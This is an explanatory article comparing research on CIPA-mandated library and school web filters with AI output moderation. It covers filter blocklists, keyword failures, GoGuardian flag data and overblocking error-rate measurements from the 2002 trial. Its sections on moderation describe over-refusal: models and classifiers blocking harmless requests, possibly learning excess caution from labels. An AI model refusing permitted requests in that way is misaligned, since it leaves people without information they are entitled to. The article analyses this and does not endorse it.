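# What Studies of Library and School Web Filters Predict for AI Output Moderation

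## What did the law require of libraries and schools, and what is AI output moderation?

A web filter is software that checks each page a computer requests and either lets it load or shows a notice in its place. In the United States, the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA) requires schools and libraries to use a filter if they take certain federal money. Researchers, courts and journalists have since counted how often filters block harmless pages and how often they let through pages they are meant to block. Companies that offer generative AI, meaning systems that write text or make pictures on request, now similarly screen what users ask for and what the models produce. This practice is known as AI output moderation.

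Web filters and AI output moderation both sort speech automatically, in volumes no human staff could read, under rules set by someone other than the reader. Web filters have the longer history, including an eight-day trial whose outcome depended mainly on what they could and could not do, so their record is a basis for a first guess at what AI moderation will get wrong.

### What CIPA requires

CIPA became law on December 21, 2000, as one title of a large spending bill. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 106–554* makes filtering a condition of receiving certain federal money, not a requirement for every school and library. The main source of that money is the E-rate, which discounts internet service. For institutions that don't use the E-rate, the condition applies to library grants under the Library Services and Technology Act and to some federal school aid, when the money would pay for internet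 access or for computers that use it.

The E-rate takes 20 to 90 percent off the price of internet access and network equipment, with the largest discounts going to the poorest communities. About 47 million students and library patrons rely on connections it subsidizes, at a cost of roughly $2.5 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund's E-Rate Program* (2026). A district that objects to filtering can turn down the discount, but a poor district gives up more by doing so.

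To get the money, a school or library must certify that it runs a "technology protection measure", the statute's term for a filter. The filter has to guard against three kinds of material:

- visual depictions that are obscene, as federal criminal law defines the word;
- child pornography, again as federal criminal law defines it;
- when a minor is at the computer, visual depictions that are "harmful to minors".

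The law defines a minor as anyone under 17. A picture is harmful to minors only if it meets all three of the law's tests. Taken as a whole, it must appeal to a prurient interest in nudity, sex or excretion. It must show sexual acts, sexual contact or a lewd exhibition of the genitals in a way that is patently offensive for minors. It must also lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. These categories are narrow. Much pornography is not legally obscene, and adults have a constitutional right to look at it.

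CIPA covers only pictures, so a page with only text falls outside it however explicit the words are. But the act does not stop schools and libraries from blocking other material. It leaves the local school board or library to decide what is "inappropriate for minors," and it bars federal agencies from setting criteria or reviewing the decision. What a filter blocks in practice therefore depends on local policy and on the categories its vendor offers. In its *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling* (2002), the United States District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that no vendor's category definition was identical to the legal definition of obscenity, child pornography or material harmful to minors.

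The filter must run whenever anyone uses the computers, including adults, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the E-rate, interpreted this to include machines that only staff use. An adult can ask for the filter to be turned off. Under the statute, an authorized staff member "may" disable it for "bona fide research or other lawful purpose", but is not required to. The Universal Service Administrative Company, which runs the program day to day, suggests in its guidance page *CIPA* that a library could use a sign-in page where an adult affirms a lawful purpose. The E-rate rules allow the filter to be disabled only while an adult is using the computer, so staff at an E-rate library can't turn it off for a fifteen-year-old with a biology assignment. The provisions on library grants and school aid have no such age limit.

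Each institution must also adopt an internet safety policy, give public notice of it and hold at least one public meeting. Schools, but not libraries, must monitor what minors do online, and since 2012 they have had to certify that they teach students about appropriate online behavior.

CIPA sets no standard for how accurate a filter must be. When the FCC wrote its first rules, in *Federal-State Joint Board on Universal Service; Children's Internet Protection Act* (2001), some commenters asked it to make schools and libraries certify that their filters were effective. The FCC declined, reasoning that the statute did not require this and that it would be a burden. Other commenters wanted each institution to report how often its filter succeeded, how often it failed, and how often it blocked plainly appropriate material. The FCC also rejected this, adding that it presumed Congress had not meant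 to penalize institutions that acted reasonably and in good faith.

A school or library that knowingly breaks its E-rate certification must repay its discounts for the period, but one that blocks too much owes nothing under the act. The rules also led to no official count of filter errors. Congress told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration to open an inquiry into whether filters met the needs of educational institutions, but the error rates came from litigants, researchers and reporters.

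CIPA is still in force. The trial court struck down its library provisions in 2002, but the Supreme Court upheld them a year later. In June 2026 the FCC opened a review of its rules with a notice, *Ensuring Children's Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026). The FCC currently applies the filtering duty only to computers that the school or library owns. It is asking whether to extend the duty to students' own phones and laptops on the school network, and whether to revisit its 2011 conclusion that schools need not block social networking sites as a class. The notice briefly mentions AI chatbots in a list of kinds of screen time that are not its focus. CIPA would presumably cover an obscene picture from an online image generator, as it would any other obscene picture on a library screen, but it would not cover a chatbot's written answer.

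### How AI moderation works

Moderation can sit inside the AI model or around it. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, draws the line between moderation that comes built into a model and moderation that someone adds to it as a filter. Many products use both. Suppose a student asks a chatbot how nerve agents act on the body. In a system with every layer in place, the request goes through these steps:

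1. The prompt arrives and an input classifier scores it. A classifier is a model whose only job is to estimate how likely it is that a text belongs to a forbidden category. If the score is above a set threshold, the process stops and the student sees a notice.
2. If the score is below the threshold, the prompt goes on to the generating model. Training has taught this model to answer some requests and decline others, so it may explain the chemistry, give a partial answer or say that it cannot help.
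3. An output classifier scores the answer, either once it is complete or while the model is still writing. A score above the threshold stops the answer, sometimes in the middle of a sentence.
4. Whatever remains reaches the student.

Some products have only one of the two classifiers, and some rely on the model's training alone. The added filter can also be a list of banned words. Gahntz gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that for a time banned words about the human reproductive system. A user who typed "cervix" got no picture, whatever else was in the prompt.

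The operator picks the threshold. If the student's question scores 0.62 and the threshold is 0.7, the question passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 blocks it, along with every other prompt that scores between 0.6 and 0.7, dangerous or not.

A classifier can also return more than a verdict of safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a moderation classifier that anyone can download, returns that verdict along with the main policy category at issue, a confidence score for that category, and any other categories that apply. An application might then block a prompt outright when the classifier labels it, with high confidence, a request for help with a cyberattack, but send a less certain case about regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

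A refusal by the model differs from a block by a classifier, though both can leave the student without an answer. A refusal may give a reason or offer a safer version of the answer, and a student who explains the assignment may get a different reply from the same model. A classifier blocks text when the text's score crosses a threshold, and the student typically sees a stock message. An operator can loosen a classifier by changing that threshold, whereas changing how a model refuses usually means retraining it or rewriting its standing instructions. An outside tester often cannot tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the text. The term over-refusal covers both when the request is harmless.

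More than one party may set the rules for an AI model's output. The developer trains the model and publishes a usage policy, and a company that builds the model into its own app can add restrictions. Gahntz notes that Snapchat did this for its My AI chatbot. Library filtering works in roughly the same way, since what a patron can see depends on a federal statute, a vendor's categories and a local board's choice among those categories.

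### Two errors and three rates

A filter or classifier can make two kinds of error. Overblocking is blocking material that the rule in force does not cover, and underblocking is letting through material that it does cover.

Whether a block counts as an error depends on which rule is applied. CIPA covers only pictures, so blocking an erotic short story with no illustrations is a mistake under the statute, but it is correct under the policy of a library that has chosen to exclude all sexual content. Anyone counting errors has to choose a rule first, and two careful people who choose different rules can get different totals from the same log.

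The size of the error also depends on what one divides by. Geoffrey Nunberg, a linguist who testified for the libraries and other plaintiffs in the CIPA case, explained the point with animal pictures. A system searches a collection of 1,000 pictures for dogs. It returns 100 pictures, of which 80 show dogs and 20 show cats, horses and deer. Suppose the collection holds 200 dogs in all. The full count is then:

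| | Dogs | Other animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned as dogs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not returned | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If "returned" stands for "blocked" and dogs stand for the material that the rule covers, the table yields three error rates.

- The *wrong-block share* is the fraction of everything blocked that should not have been: 20 of 100, or 20 percent. Information scientists report the same fact as a precision of 80 percent.
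- The *miss rate* is the fraction of everything that should be blocked that gets through: 120 of 200, or 60 percent. The matching term is a recall of 40 percent.
- The *false-positive rate* is the fraction of everything harmless that is blocked: 20 of 800, or 2.5 percent. Nunberg's example stops short of this one, but the figures supply it.

The same 20 mistakes can be reported as an error rate of 20 percent or of 2.5 percent. The United States District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania used the first measure when it likened Nunberg's system to a filter that "overblocked at a rate of 20%". A vendor could just as accurately quote the second for the same product. The first measure, the wrong-block share, is the percentage of blocked pages that were blocked by mistake. The second, the false-positive rate, comes closer to the experience of a reader who wants only harmless material.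 In this case, that reader would meet a wrong block once in 40 requests.

What links the two is the base rate, the fraction of all the material passing through that should be blocked. In the example it is 200 in 1,000, or 20 percent. With B for the base rate, F for the false-positive rate and M for the miss rate, the relation is:

wrong-block share = F(1 − B) ÷ [F(1 − B) + (1 − M)B]

Suppose the same system searches a collection with only 10 dogs in 1,000 pictures. It finds 4 of the dogs and also returns 2.5 percent of the 990 other animals, or about 25 pictures. The wrong-block share rises from 20 percent to about 86 percent, although the system is no worse at telling a dog from a cat. Where forbidden material is rare, even a filter with a low false-positive rate can be wrong in most of its blocks.

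A system's false-positive rate also varies with the harmless material it receives. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, had a false-positive rate of 1.50 percent on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05 percent on a harder set.

Which rate a study reports often depends on what the researchers could count. The public library in Tacoma, Washington, one of the libraries whose records were evidence in the CIPA trial, logged only the sites that its filter blocked. An expert can calculate a wrong-block share from such a log, but not a false-positive rate or a miss rate, because the log omits the pages that loaded. Testing an AI classifier on a prepared set of harmless prompts gives a false-positive rate. Calculating the wrong-block share also requires the miss rate and the proportion of real traffic that is harmful.

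## How did web filters decide what to block, and why did they go wrong?

The first home filters looked for listed words and phrases. When one appeared on the screen, Net Nanny froze the computer, and the child had to fetch a parent to restart it. In a 1995 newspaper interview quoted in Tedium (2025), Net Nanny's founder, Gordon Ross, gave "sex" and "What's your name?" as examples of listed terms.

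By the time Congress passed CIPA, the most widely used filters had switched from matching words to using lists of web addresses. *Written Testimony of David Burt* (Burt, 2000), given to a federal commission on behalf of the filter vendor N2H2, explained that word-matching software had trouble telling a news story about the pornography business from pornography, so N2H2 and its largest competitors relied on addresses that a person had checked. Bennett Haselton, who ran the anti-filtering site Peacefire and disagreed with vendors about almost everything else, confirmed this in *A Critique of Filtering* (Haselton, 2002). He wrote that the popular idea of a filter that blocked any page with "sex" in its first paragraph had been out of date for years.

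Vendors still used word matching, but they ran it in their own offices instead of on the customer's computer. It helped determine which pages reached a reviewer and sometimes what label they got.

### How vendors built their lists

The United States District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania heard evidence on four filters: Cyber Patrol, SmartFilter, Websense and N2H2's Bess. All four worked in basically the same way. When a patron requested a page, the filter looked up its address in a stored list. If the list put that address in a category the library had chosen to block, the patron saw a denial screen. The filter didn't need to read the page at that moment, so its accuracy depended on the list.

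Vendors treated their methods as trade secrets, and the court based its account of them largely on Nunberg's testimony. The court divided the vendors' work into two stages, harvesting and winnowing.

In the harvesting stage, a vendor collected addresses that might belong in one of its categories. No vendor tried to examine the whole Web, which then had about two billion pages that search engines could in principle reach. Vendors typed key words into search engines, followed links from directories of pornography, checked newly registered site names, bought lists from other companies and went through customers' logs. They also ran spiders, programs that follow the links on one page to find others. Spiders found fewer new sites as they went on, because links tend to lead back to the same sites. In the court's illustration, the links from 1,000 sites might turn up 500 new adult sites, and the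 links from another 1,000 only 250.

Search engines had indexed only about half of the pages within their reach, and they searched text, not images, so a page of explicit photographs with no text would not turn up. Harvesting pages through search engines was therefore weakest at finding pictures, the only material CIPA covers.

Burt argued that critics made too much of the Web's size. Most new pages need no label, and pornography sites try to attract visitors, so a vendor can find them as easily as visitors can. This is a fair point about commercial pornography, but it works less well for the sites the court described that no other page links to and that advertise by mass email. It also leaves out the harmless pages that a vendor's software collects. By Burt's own figures, N2H2 added only about one in four of the addresses that its software had picked out.

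In the winnowing stage, the vendor sorted what it had collected. Some programs looked for key words. Others used a statistical classifier, which learned from documents that people had already sorted how much weight to give each word or other feature. Today's moderation classifiers also learn from labeled examples, but they use far more capable models. The trial court found that the classifiers of 2002 missed distinctions that any person would see. None of the vendors that gave evidence used image-recognition software.

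Human reviewers were supposed to catch the mistakes, but they had little time. Burt told the commission in 2000 that N2H2 had the equivalent of 60 full-time reviewers, who spent about two minutes on each address. The following year, in *Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman*, Edelman, a Harvard student who tested the four products for the plaintiffs, reported much smaller numbers from the vendors' sworn testimony. N2H2 had twelve reviewers and expected each to review about 50 sites an hour, or one every 72 seconds. SmartFilter had eight reviewers. Reviewers also had customer support and other duties. Even if they did nothing else, twelve people at that pace would review 24,000 sites in a forty-hour week, while the Web was gaining about 1.5 million pages a day.

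The court expected reviewers to make errors because they were bored, or because they were overzealous and blocked doubtful pages in case a customer took offense. No vendor trained its reviewers in the legal definitions of obscenity or of material harmful to minors.

Vendors categorized some pages without human review. N2H2 acknowledged that its software alone put certain sites in the Pornography category, and Edelman suspected that the practice went further than vendors admitted. One of his examples was the-strippers.com, the site of a business that strips varnish from wooden furniture. Cyber Patrol categorized it as "Adult/Sexually Explicit" and Websense as "Sex". He reasoned that nobody who had opened such a small, plain site could have chosen those labels, so they probably came from the words in its name. This is an inference, but a better explanation is hard to think of.

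Reviewers could also judge the same words differently depending on who had published them. Haselton described an experiment in which Peacefire posted anti-gay statements on free hosting services and reported the pages to several vendors as hate speech. The vendors agreed to block them. Peacefire then revealed that it had copied every statement from the sites of Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian organization, and the radio host Dr. Laura, and asked the vendors to block those sites too. None had done so by the time Haselton wrote. He concluded that vendors took a publisher's influence into account. Influence can't have been the whole explanation, since Cyber Patrol did block the American Family Association, another conservative group, after Haselton complained about its anti-gay rhetoric.

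Vendors sold their lists of sites sorted into categories. N2H2 offered 35 categories, from Alcohol to Weapons, and seven exceptions, such as Education and Medical, that could override a block. An exception helped only if someone had applied it to the site. In November 2001, 2.9 percent of the sites that N2H2 labeled "Sex" also carried the "Medical" label. Customers could add or remove single addresses, but vendors encrypted the lists, so a librarian who blocked "Sex" had no practical way of knowing everything the category covered.

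The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) found that schools routinely block much more than CIPA requires. If a school has chosen to block a category, blocking a page under it is overblocking only when the page doesn't belong in that category.

### Errors that came from addresses

A large site may have thousands of pages, so reviewers usually looked at the front page, perhaps sampled a few others, and then labeled the whole site. The court called this "inheritance", because the lower pages inherit the label of the top one. Every vendor that gave evidence put all of Playboy's site in an adult category, including pages that contained only the text of interviews with politicians. The Markup's *Online Censorship in Schools Leaves Teachers in the Lurch Too* (2024) describes a teacher who asked students to read Emily Dickinson's letters, which are free on Archive.org,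 but the school district blocked the whole site, which holds 44 million digitized books and texts.

N2H2 labeled every page of Salon, an online magazine of news and culture, "Sex, Profanity" because the magazine ran a regular column on sexual topics. A student looking for Salon's political reporting would have seen the same denial screen as someone looking for the column.

**Shared IP addresses.** An IP address is the number that computers use to find a server. One server can hold thousands of unrelated sites, so a vendor that puts its IP address on a blocklist blocks them all. *Web Sites Sharing IP Addresses* (Edelman, 2003) found that more than 87 percent of active domain names (the readable names of sites) shared an IP address with at least one other, and more than two thirds shared one with fifty or more. *Attachment 2*, an exhibit from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights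 group, used these data to show which sites might be affected. One was the campaign site of Josh Cohen, an alderman in Annapolis, Maryland, which had the same IP address as 2001dirtyjokes.com and more than 340 other names.

These figures show how much blocking an IP address could catch, but not how often vendors did it. At the workshop where Haselton spoke, Susan Getgood said that Cyber Patrol once had this kind of bug, but that its network versions for schools and libraries no longer did. According to the same discussion, Bess checked the site's name, so it should not have had the problem.

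Sharing IP addresses has since become nearly universal. In *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues found that by February 2025 only 0.2 percent of names ending in .com, .net or .org had an IP address to themselves. They also report that when Austrian courts ordered internet providers to block several sites by IP address in 2022, people in Austria lost access to thousands of other sites.

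A filter that goes by addresses can't tell which page a patron is reading through a translation site, because the browser shows the translator's address. The same is true of anonymizers, which fetch pages on a reader's behalf, and of caches, the stored copies that search engines keep. Vendors called these "loophole" sites and often blocked them outright. Edelman found the translation service tranexp.com blocked. In *Internet Filters*, a review of filter studies for the Brennan Center for Justice, Heins, Cho and Feldman (2006) reported that the filter Bess blocked every image search on Google and AltaVista as pornography.

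Vendors deliberately overblocked cached pages, because a filter that left caches open would let patrons reach any page on the Web. The trial court noted that the great majority of cached pages were harmless.

Labels went out of date because pages changed often and vendors gave priority to new sites over those already on the list. N2H2 usually rechecked a site only if a customer complained. If a pornography site closed and its IP address passed to a new owner, the new owner's site could be blocked. A site that a reviewer had cleared could also add explicit pictures and stay unblocked.

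These causes don't account for every wrong block. All four products blocked a page about bad breath under a sexual category. The court wrote that the wrongly blocked pages fit no neat pattern and that it was difficult to tell why many were on the lists.

### Four ways that matching words fails

A keyword filter compares a page's text with a list of words or phrases. The court illustrated the basic difficulty with two imaginary rules. A filter that blocks any page with the word "sex" will miss little but block many harmless pages. A filter that blocks only pages with the phrase "free pictures of people having sex" will block few harmless pages but miss much of what it should block. Changing the length of the list doesn't solve the problem, because keyword filters fail in four different ways.

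**A listed string sits inside another word.** A filter blocked a page about the exploration of Mars because its file name, marsexpl.html, contains "sex". Cyber Patrol blocked a page belonging to Haselton's friend Frank because "ank" was on its list. Customers could read that list, and the company had apparently shortened words such as "spanking" to avoid offending parents. Middlesex County is another well-known example. This is the easiest of the four failures to fix, since a program can match only whole words.

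**The word has two meanings.** Matching only whole words does not prevent this kind of error. Heins and colleagues report that four products blocked the official site of Dick Armey, then the House majority leader, and that SurfWatch blocked the Archie R. Dykes Medical Library at the University of Kansas because of its name. The Free Expression Policy Project's *Internet Filters* (2006), a summary of the same review, adds the example of "magna cum laude". Longer phrases can also be ambiguous. CYBERsitter blocked an Amnesty International news item about "at least 21" people killed or wounded in Indonesia because "least 21" was on its list, presumably to catch the age warnings on pornography sites. A program has to consider the neighboring words to get these cases right.

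Filters sometimes blocked or mislabeled pages that discussed a harmful subject without promoting it. SmartFilter blocked *Marijuana: Facts for Teens*, a brochure from the National Institute on Drug Abuse, and Websense put a Holocaust remembrance page under "Racism/Hate". Both products worked from lists, and nobody outside the companies knows how those labels arose, but word matching would produce these mistakes. "Marijuana" means the same drug in a government brochure as in a dealer's advertisement, and the two may share much of their vocabulary, but their purposes differ. The problem especially affects health information, history and news, because a page that warns about something, records it or reports it generally has to name it.

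**Some harmful pages lack the listed words.** A text search can't detect a photograph without a caption, and it won't find Playboy's name if the name appears only as a logo. Pages in other languages also got less attention, because reviewers at most vendors worked mainly in English. Early attempts to examine the pictures themselves failed. Haselton tested a home filter that was supposed to recognize pornographic images on 50 pornographic and 50 non-pornographic images, and it did no better than chance. A later version counted skin-colored pixels, and it scored pornography and photographs of faces exactly the same.

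Adding words to the list can catch pages the filter missed, but each new word can also cause one of the other three mistakes.

### What GoGuardian flagged

Keyword matching on live pages returned to schools through monitoring software, which reports what students look at. GoGuardian, one of the most common products, can block sites, but it also scans the pages students open and alerts staff when it finds a listed word. These alerts, called flags, do not block the page, but they show what a keyword list catches during ordinary browsing.

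The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes this kind of monitoring, used public-records laws to ask 27 school districts for their data. Eight supplied data and two supplied partial records. In early 2023 GoGuardian told the researchers that it had removed foreign-language terms and terms related to LGBTQ topics from its keyword list. The researchers went back to the eight districts, and three provided full new datasets. Maass, Barnett and Kelley reported in *GoGuardian* that little had improved beyond the removal of foreign slang such as "huevos", which had caused breakfast menus to be flagged.

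The following examples come from their analysis:

| What the student opened | Words flagged | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on punctuation; pages about Columbus (Cristóbal Colón) | colon | Two meanings |
| Texas Driver Handbook | cocaine | A warning about the drug |
| Book of Genesis on Bible.com | naked | An ordinary word in scripture |
| Columbia University article on a flat Earth | anal, screwing, suicide | Readers' comments |
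| National Archives page on the U.S. Constitution | bloody, Nazi | Titles of other items, in the page's code |
| Walgreens store hours | hardcore | The address of an image |

In the Lake Travis district in Texas, the word "colon" alone set off more than 900 flags in February and March 2023. GoGuardian scanned a page's underlying code as well as its visible text, so it flagged students for words they may never have seen. The last three rows show this problem, which is not among the four failures above.

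Imperial Unified, a California district with about 4,400 students, had 9,387 flagged visits in six days. More than 1,000 were searches for "unblocked" video games (copies that get past school filters), and another 2,000 were visits to pages connected with such games. Forty-four were visits to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's site. The researchers found very little browsing related to pornography. GoGuardian told them that its revised list contained only terms directly linked to schools' CIPA requirements on explicit and harmful content. That claim is hard to reconcile with terms such as "colon" and "unblocked", or with the fact that CIPA's blocking rule concerns pictures.

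The study also found flags on dozens of pages about gay and transgender topics, most often for the words "sex" or "sexual", which are hard to avoid when writing about the subject. Of 43 songs on Spotify that GoGuardian flagged in Imperial over 30 days, 85 percent were by Black artists. EFF took this as a sign of bias in the word list. That may well be right, but the study doesn't report what share of all the songs students played were by Black artists, so we can't tell how disproportionate the flags were.

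Maass and colleagues concluded that most flagged pages were unobjectionable, but they chose their examples from tens of thousands of records and did not calculate an error rate. Their evidence is therefore much more useful for understanding how the errors arise than for estimating how often they occur.

GoGuardian also sold a more sophisticated feature, Smart Alerts. It used machine learning to analyze a page's text in context, and sent an alert when its confidence score for explicit content was at least 50 percent. Only one district, Alvord in Texas, supplied Smart Alerts in a form the researchers could analyze closely. They considered two of the dozens of "explicit" alerts correct: one for the lyrics of a Cardi B song and one for a search for pictures of breasts. Others were for a full-screen calculator, advice on how to stop thumb-sucking and a short story by Gabriel García Márquez.

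If a confidence score of 50 percent meant a 50 percent chance of being right, at least half of the alerts should have been right. The sample comes from one district, but the actual share fell too far below that to be explained by chance. A low base rate may be part of the explanation, since students hardly ever opened an explicit page.

The company's suicide-risk classifier, Beacon, seems to have done better, but the evidence is only a couple of dozen alerts from one Florida district and one from Alvord. Most of the Florida alerts followed searches plainly about suicide, which the researchers thought was because people use specific, unambiguous phrases on the subject. But Beacon also reported a student who had looked up the crossword clue "Western necktie" on a site that offered "noose" as an answer.

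### Which errors need a list of addresses

The errors involving inherited labels, shared IP addresses, blocked translators and outdated labels all occur because the vendor stores a label for an address and applies it to whatever appears there. A moderation classifier that scores each prompt and answer has no stored label to reuse, so it cannot make these errors. For example, it could not block all of Salon because of one column, since it would score each article separately.

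This advantage depends on what text the operator gives the classifier. GoGuardian flagged hidden code and readers' comments because it scanned more than the student had asked to read. An operator runs a similar risk if its classifier scores a whole conversation or a long attached document, since one alarming passage could block the answer to a harmless question.

The errors that come from words are more likely to carry over to AI moderation, though not equally. Banned strings inside other words should cause errors only in products that still use a plain list of banned terms. Words with two meanings should be a much smaller problem for a modern language model than for Cyber Patrol, because the model processes the whole sentence. Pages that discuss a harmful subject for a good reason are harder to classify, because the classifier has to judge purpose as well as topic. The experience with Smart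 Alerts suggests that machine learning may not solve this problem, although Smart Alerts was weaker than the best classifiers now in use. Classifiers could also repeat the opposite error and miss harmful text that avoids the expected words or is in a language they handle poorly.

Human judgment also affects what gets blocked. When filter reviewers blocked doubtful pages to be safe, they made any mistakes one at a time, and a customer who noticed one could ask for a correction. A moderation classifier learns from examples labeled by people or other models. If those labels lean toward caution, the classifier can learn to do the same with every similar text, and correcting one answer would not change that.

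## How often did filters block the wrong pages?

Between 2000 and 2002, four people measured the error rate of Cyber Patrol, one of the filters in the CIPA trial. A representative of a rival vendor got 0.073 percent, a librarian 2 percent, a government witness 6.34 percent and an anti-filtering campaigner 81 percent. Cyber Patrol's block list changed during that time, but most of the difference comes from how each person counted.

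In the 2001 first edition of their review, Heins and colleagues gathered more than 70 filter tests and reported that nearly all showed substantial overblocking. Many of those tests only collected examples, which prove that errors happen but not how often. A smaller group of researchers tried to measure the error rate.

### Counts from library logs

For the trial, the government hired Cory Finnell, a data consultant who had spent more than a year building a reporting tool for N2H2. He obtained logs from three public library systems that already used filters. Tacoma's logs listed every site that Cyber Patrol blocked in August 2001. Westerville, Ohio, which used Websense, had only three days of logs because its system overwrote old ones. Greenville, South Carolina, which used N2H2, supplied two weeks of logs.

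Finnell and three helpers opened the blocked sites and checked each against the vendor's definition of the category that had triggered the block. According to the United States District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, they judged the block to be wrong for 53 of 836 sites in Tacoma (6.34 percent), 27 of 185 in Westerville (14.59 percent), and 5.41 percent of sites in Greenville. Because the Westerville sample was small, the true rate there could have been anywhere from about 10 to 20 percent.

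The Greenville figure is too low. Heins and colleagues report that Finnell first found 154 wrong blocks among 1,674 sites, about 9 percent, and then adjusted for corrections that N2H2 had since made. Judging by the totals, he dropped 67 corrected sites, which left 87 errors in 1,607. But patrons in August 2001 were using the uncorrected list, so 9 percent better describes what they experienced. Finnell's adjustment also allowed only for corrections, although updates can add new mistakes, as Edelman and Nunberg both pointed out.

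The court treated all three rates as minimums, partly because Finnell counted each site once, no matter how many times patrons had requested it. In Tacoma, this reduced 2,812 blocked requests to 895 sites, of which his team could still open 836. When Nunberg counted requests instead, he calculated that more than 50 percent of the blocked requests in both Tacoma and Westerville were wrongly blocked.

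Finnell also kept no copies of the pages. On cross-examination, the plaintiffs showed him screenshots of sites he had judged correctly blocked, and he admitted that they showed only benign material. He suggested that the sites had changed since his review, which nobody could check. Nunberg found other doubtful verdicts in the Greenville list, including those on an Icelandic internet provider and *The Journal of Contemporary Obituaries*, and estimated that at least 20 percent of the blocks there were wrong.

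The court's remaining reason, that patrons knew about the filters and may have stayed away from borderline sites, is less convincing. Patrons who wanted pornography had even more reason to stay away. If they did, the filters made fewer correct blocks, which would raise the share of blocks that were wrong.

David Biek, the head librarian at Tacoma's main branch, tested his library's filter. He randomly sampled 786 of 3,733 blocks from October 2000. He judged 2 percent of the sample wrong under Cyber Patrol's definitions and 4 percent wrong under the library's policy, which excluded only certain graphic pictures. He kept neither his raw data nor copies of the pages, so the court could not verify the result.

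Biek's figure of 2 percent is hard to reconcile with Nunberg's of more than 50 percent, because both apparently counted individual blocks by the same filter in the same library. A few frequently requested sites may explain the difference. In a month with 2,812 blocked requests, one harmless site that patrons kept retrying could account for hundreds of them. Counting requests comes closest to measuring what patrons experienced, but it makes the result depend heavily on which popular sites the vendor misclassified that month.

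The lowest published figures also came from logs. In *Supplemental Testimony of David Burt*, Burt (2000) told a federal commission that Cyber Patrol had wrongly blocked 0.073 percent of all the pages users visited, N2H2's Bess 0.019 percent, and SmartFilter 0.036 percent. He based the SmartFilter figure on a count of wrong blocks by Michael Sims of the Censorware Project, a group that campaigned against filters.

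### Tests on pages that researchers chose

A log shows only what patrons asked for. To find out what else the filters blocked, Edelman collected more than 500,000 addresses from parts of the Yahoo directory unrelated to sex, such as "Government", and added similar sites that Google suggested. He also included and excluded some sites at the request of the plaintiffs' lawyers. He then ran the list through the four filters with only their sexual categories switched on.

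Of the 6,777 pages blocked by at least one filter, 5,390 were blocked by only one and just 398 by all four. If the filters had been detecting real sexual content, they would probably have agreed more often.

Joseph Janes, a professor of library science at the University of Washington, had 16 reviewers check a random sample of these blocks. They judged whether a librarian would want the site in a collection or would send a patron to it. They said yes for 474 of 699 sites, or 68 percent, and no for 165. The other 60 had disappeared. The government objected, and the court agreed, that the method favored "yes", because two "yes" votes settled a site's status at once while a "no" only sent it on for a second look. But the test could also understate the errors, since a site may be useless to a librarian without being pornographic. The court concluded that at least a few thousand of the blocks were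 mistakes by any standard.

SurfControl, the maker of Cyber Patrol, more or less confirmed that its filter had wrongly blocked pages on Edelman's list. After Edelman posted the list online, a SurfControl employee visited the page, and by early 2002 Cyber Patrol had unblocked 93 percent of the listed pages that it used to block. N2H2 still blocked 55 percent of its share and Websense 76 percent. SurfControl's corrections amount to an admission of about 2,000 errors at most, because Cyber Patrol had blocked no more than 2,200 of the listed pages, by the figures in Heins and colleagues. The court mistakenly put the number at 6,302, which is 93 percent of the entire list rather than of the pages Cyber Patrol had blocked.

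Edelman's list gives a rough false-positive rate. N2H2 blocked nearly 5,000 of the 500,000 addresses on the list, or just under 1 percent, and the other three products each blocked between 0.3 and 0.5 percent. Because Edelman left out the pages that filters ought to block, the list can't show what share of the pages blocked in ordinary use are blocked wrongly.

In *Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs*, Haselton (2000) ran the first 1,000 active .com domains on the official registry list through five filters and checked the sites each one blocked as pornography. AOL's filter was wrong in 1 of 5 blocks, Bess in 7 of 26, SafeServer in 10 of 29, Cyber Patrol in 17 of 21 and SurfWatch in 42 of 51, for error rates of 20% to 82%.

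These samples of blocked pages are very small. Cyber Patrol's 17 mistakes in 21 blocks are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 60 to 92 percent, and Haselton himself warned against relying on the AOL figure. Still, even 60 percent is far above anything Finnell or Biek reported.

The Bess result comes from the second thousand domains because N2H2 seems to have corrected the errors in the first thousand. Haselton published his SurfWatch results in August. When he retested Bess in October, N2H2 had fixed every error he had found among the first 1,000 sites but none of those further down the list. Once a test set is public, a vendor can fix only the pages in it, and the next person to use that set will overestimate how good the product is.

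EFF (2003) and the Online Policy Group searched Google for topics from state-mandated curricula and ran nearly a million of the resulting pages through Bess and SurfControl's filter. They then examined a sample of the blocked pages. Of the 294 sampled pages that Bess blocked, 291 (99 percent) fell outside CIPA's criteria for blocking, as did 315 of the 324 (97 percent) that SurfControl's filter blocked. Counting explicit text as well as pictures barely changed these rates.

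EFF's stated margins of error, 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points, are too narrow for samples of that size, but with correct margins both figures would still be about 95 percent or higher. The researchers also found that the vendors had miscategorized between a third and a half of the blocked pages. SurfControl had filed a primer on punctuation under "Adult/Sexually Explicit", perhaps because of the word "period".

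The trial court gave little weight to two other sets of results, one from each side. Chris Hunter, a graduate student who testified for the plaintiffs, assembled 200 pages. A search engine generated 50 at random, and another 50 came from searches for words such as "warez", "hotmail" and "sex". The remaining 100 came from groups that had opposed earlier internet laws in court and from Yahoo listings he picked, on topics including gambling, hate speech and safe sex.

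eTesting Labs, a firm working for the government, compiled 197 pornographic sites and 99 harmless ones that might confuse a filter. It found the sites by entering phrases in Google and following links. The five filters it tested blocked between 76 percent and more than 90 percent of the pornographic sites, and between 0 and 9 percent of the harmless ones.

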